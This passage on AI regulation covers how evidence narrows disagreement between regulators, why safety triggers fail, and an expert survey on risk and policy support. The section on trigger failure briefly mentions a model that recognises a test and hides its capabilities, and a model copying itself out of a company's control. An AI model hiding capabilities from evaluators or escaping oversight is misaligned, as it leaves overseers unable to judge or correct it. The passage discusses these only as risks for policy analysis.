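Evidence can narrow the gap between the two regulators. Suppose scaling up to the next level gains 1 if the AI is safe and loses 4 if it is dangerous, so it is worthwhile when the chance of danger is below 20%. Suppose also that a safe AI always passes a given test and a dangerous one passes half the time. If we ignore any benefit from waiting longer, a regulator who puts the chance of danger at 10% would allow the next level at once. One at 50% would want three passes in a row, and one at 90% would want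 six. If the tests are quick, independent and hard to fool, the regulator at 90% would wait three tests longer than the one at 50%.

An adaptive limit can rise safely only as fast as the regulator learns, which is why Koh and Sanguanmoo stress expertise in government. This is another argument for a well-funded public testing centre. The AI Futures Project's proposed cap on monthly risk works similarly.

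### How triggers fail

Triggers and adaptive limits both depend on a warning arriving in time. Suppose the triggers in the last table go off so late that slowing down removes only a tenth of the risk instead of half. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, both triggers are worse than having none, because the false alarms do more harm than the late warnings prevent. That person therefore has reason to care about late warnings as well as false alarms.

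Companies or AI systems can also game the tests. A company could choose an easy test, or train its model to pass without making it safer. A model that recognises a test could hide what it can do. In the example with the two regulators, if a dangerous AI always passes, any number of passes is worthless as evidence of safety. Even tests that nobody games can miss risks. Mengesha cites research finding that sophisticated evaluations fail to capture how risks develop in the real world. He adds that current policies have no clear trigger for some situations, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself.

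A company may also ignore a trigger or adopt a policy that lets it do so. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals allow it to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without such safeguards. This exception is understandable, since one company's restraint may achieve little, but if every company has one, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Vague triggers also make it easier for companies to avoid acting. Mengesha argues that companies resist precise triggers because they value flexibility, and suggests that they post a bond that they forfeit if they fail to act.

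False alarms make triggers easier to ignore next time and create pressure to relax the standard. But a vague threshold may be worse than one in slightly the wrong place. In experiments that Mengesha describes, people had to pool money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold for disaster was, even among people who wanted it to succeed. This suggests governments should agree on a clear line for dangerous AI abilities even if nobody is certain it is right.

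### Does support follow the estimate?

If the break-even calculation describes how people think, support for policies with small downsides should be similar at every risk estimate, while support for those with large downsides should rise with the estimate. Field's survey of AI experts partly tests this. Besides the questions that revealed the "tool" and "agent" views of AI, it included questions about how soon people should build AGI and whether safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

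Experts' preferred pace for building AGI followed their view of the danger. Those who wanted to build it soon tended to agree that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, while those who never wanted to build it averaged 1.8. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided.

People in industry were the most likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but they objected to safety work the least. Only 17% of all respondents agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. On the same five-point scale, average agreement with that statement was 1.86 among people in industry, 2.14 among safety researchers and 2.29 among academics.

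This is roughly what the calculation predicts, but the evidence is weak. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers and 18 worked in industry, so the small differences between groups may be due to chance. It is also much easier to think that safety work isn't a waste of time than to pay for it. And the survey's nine statements don't mention compute monitoring, export controls or open-weight models, so it can't show whether support for those policies varies with people's estimates of the risk.

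People's policy preferences could also shape their estimates. Those who dislike regulation might talk themselves into a low estimate, and those who dislike AI companies into a high one. A better survey would ask each person for their estimate, how much risk they think each policy removes, and which policies they support. It would then ask which policies they would support if their estimate were 10%, and if it were 90%. Someone who gave the same answer both times about a policy as drastic as a moratorium would probably have reasons that have little to do with the probability of catastrophe.
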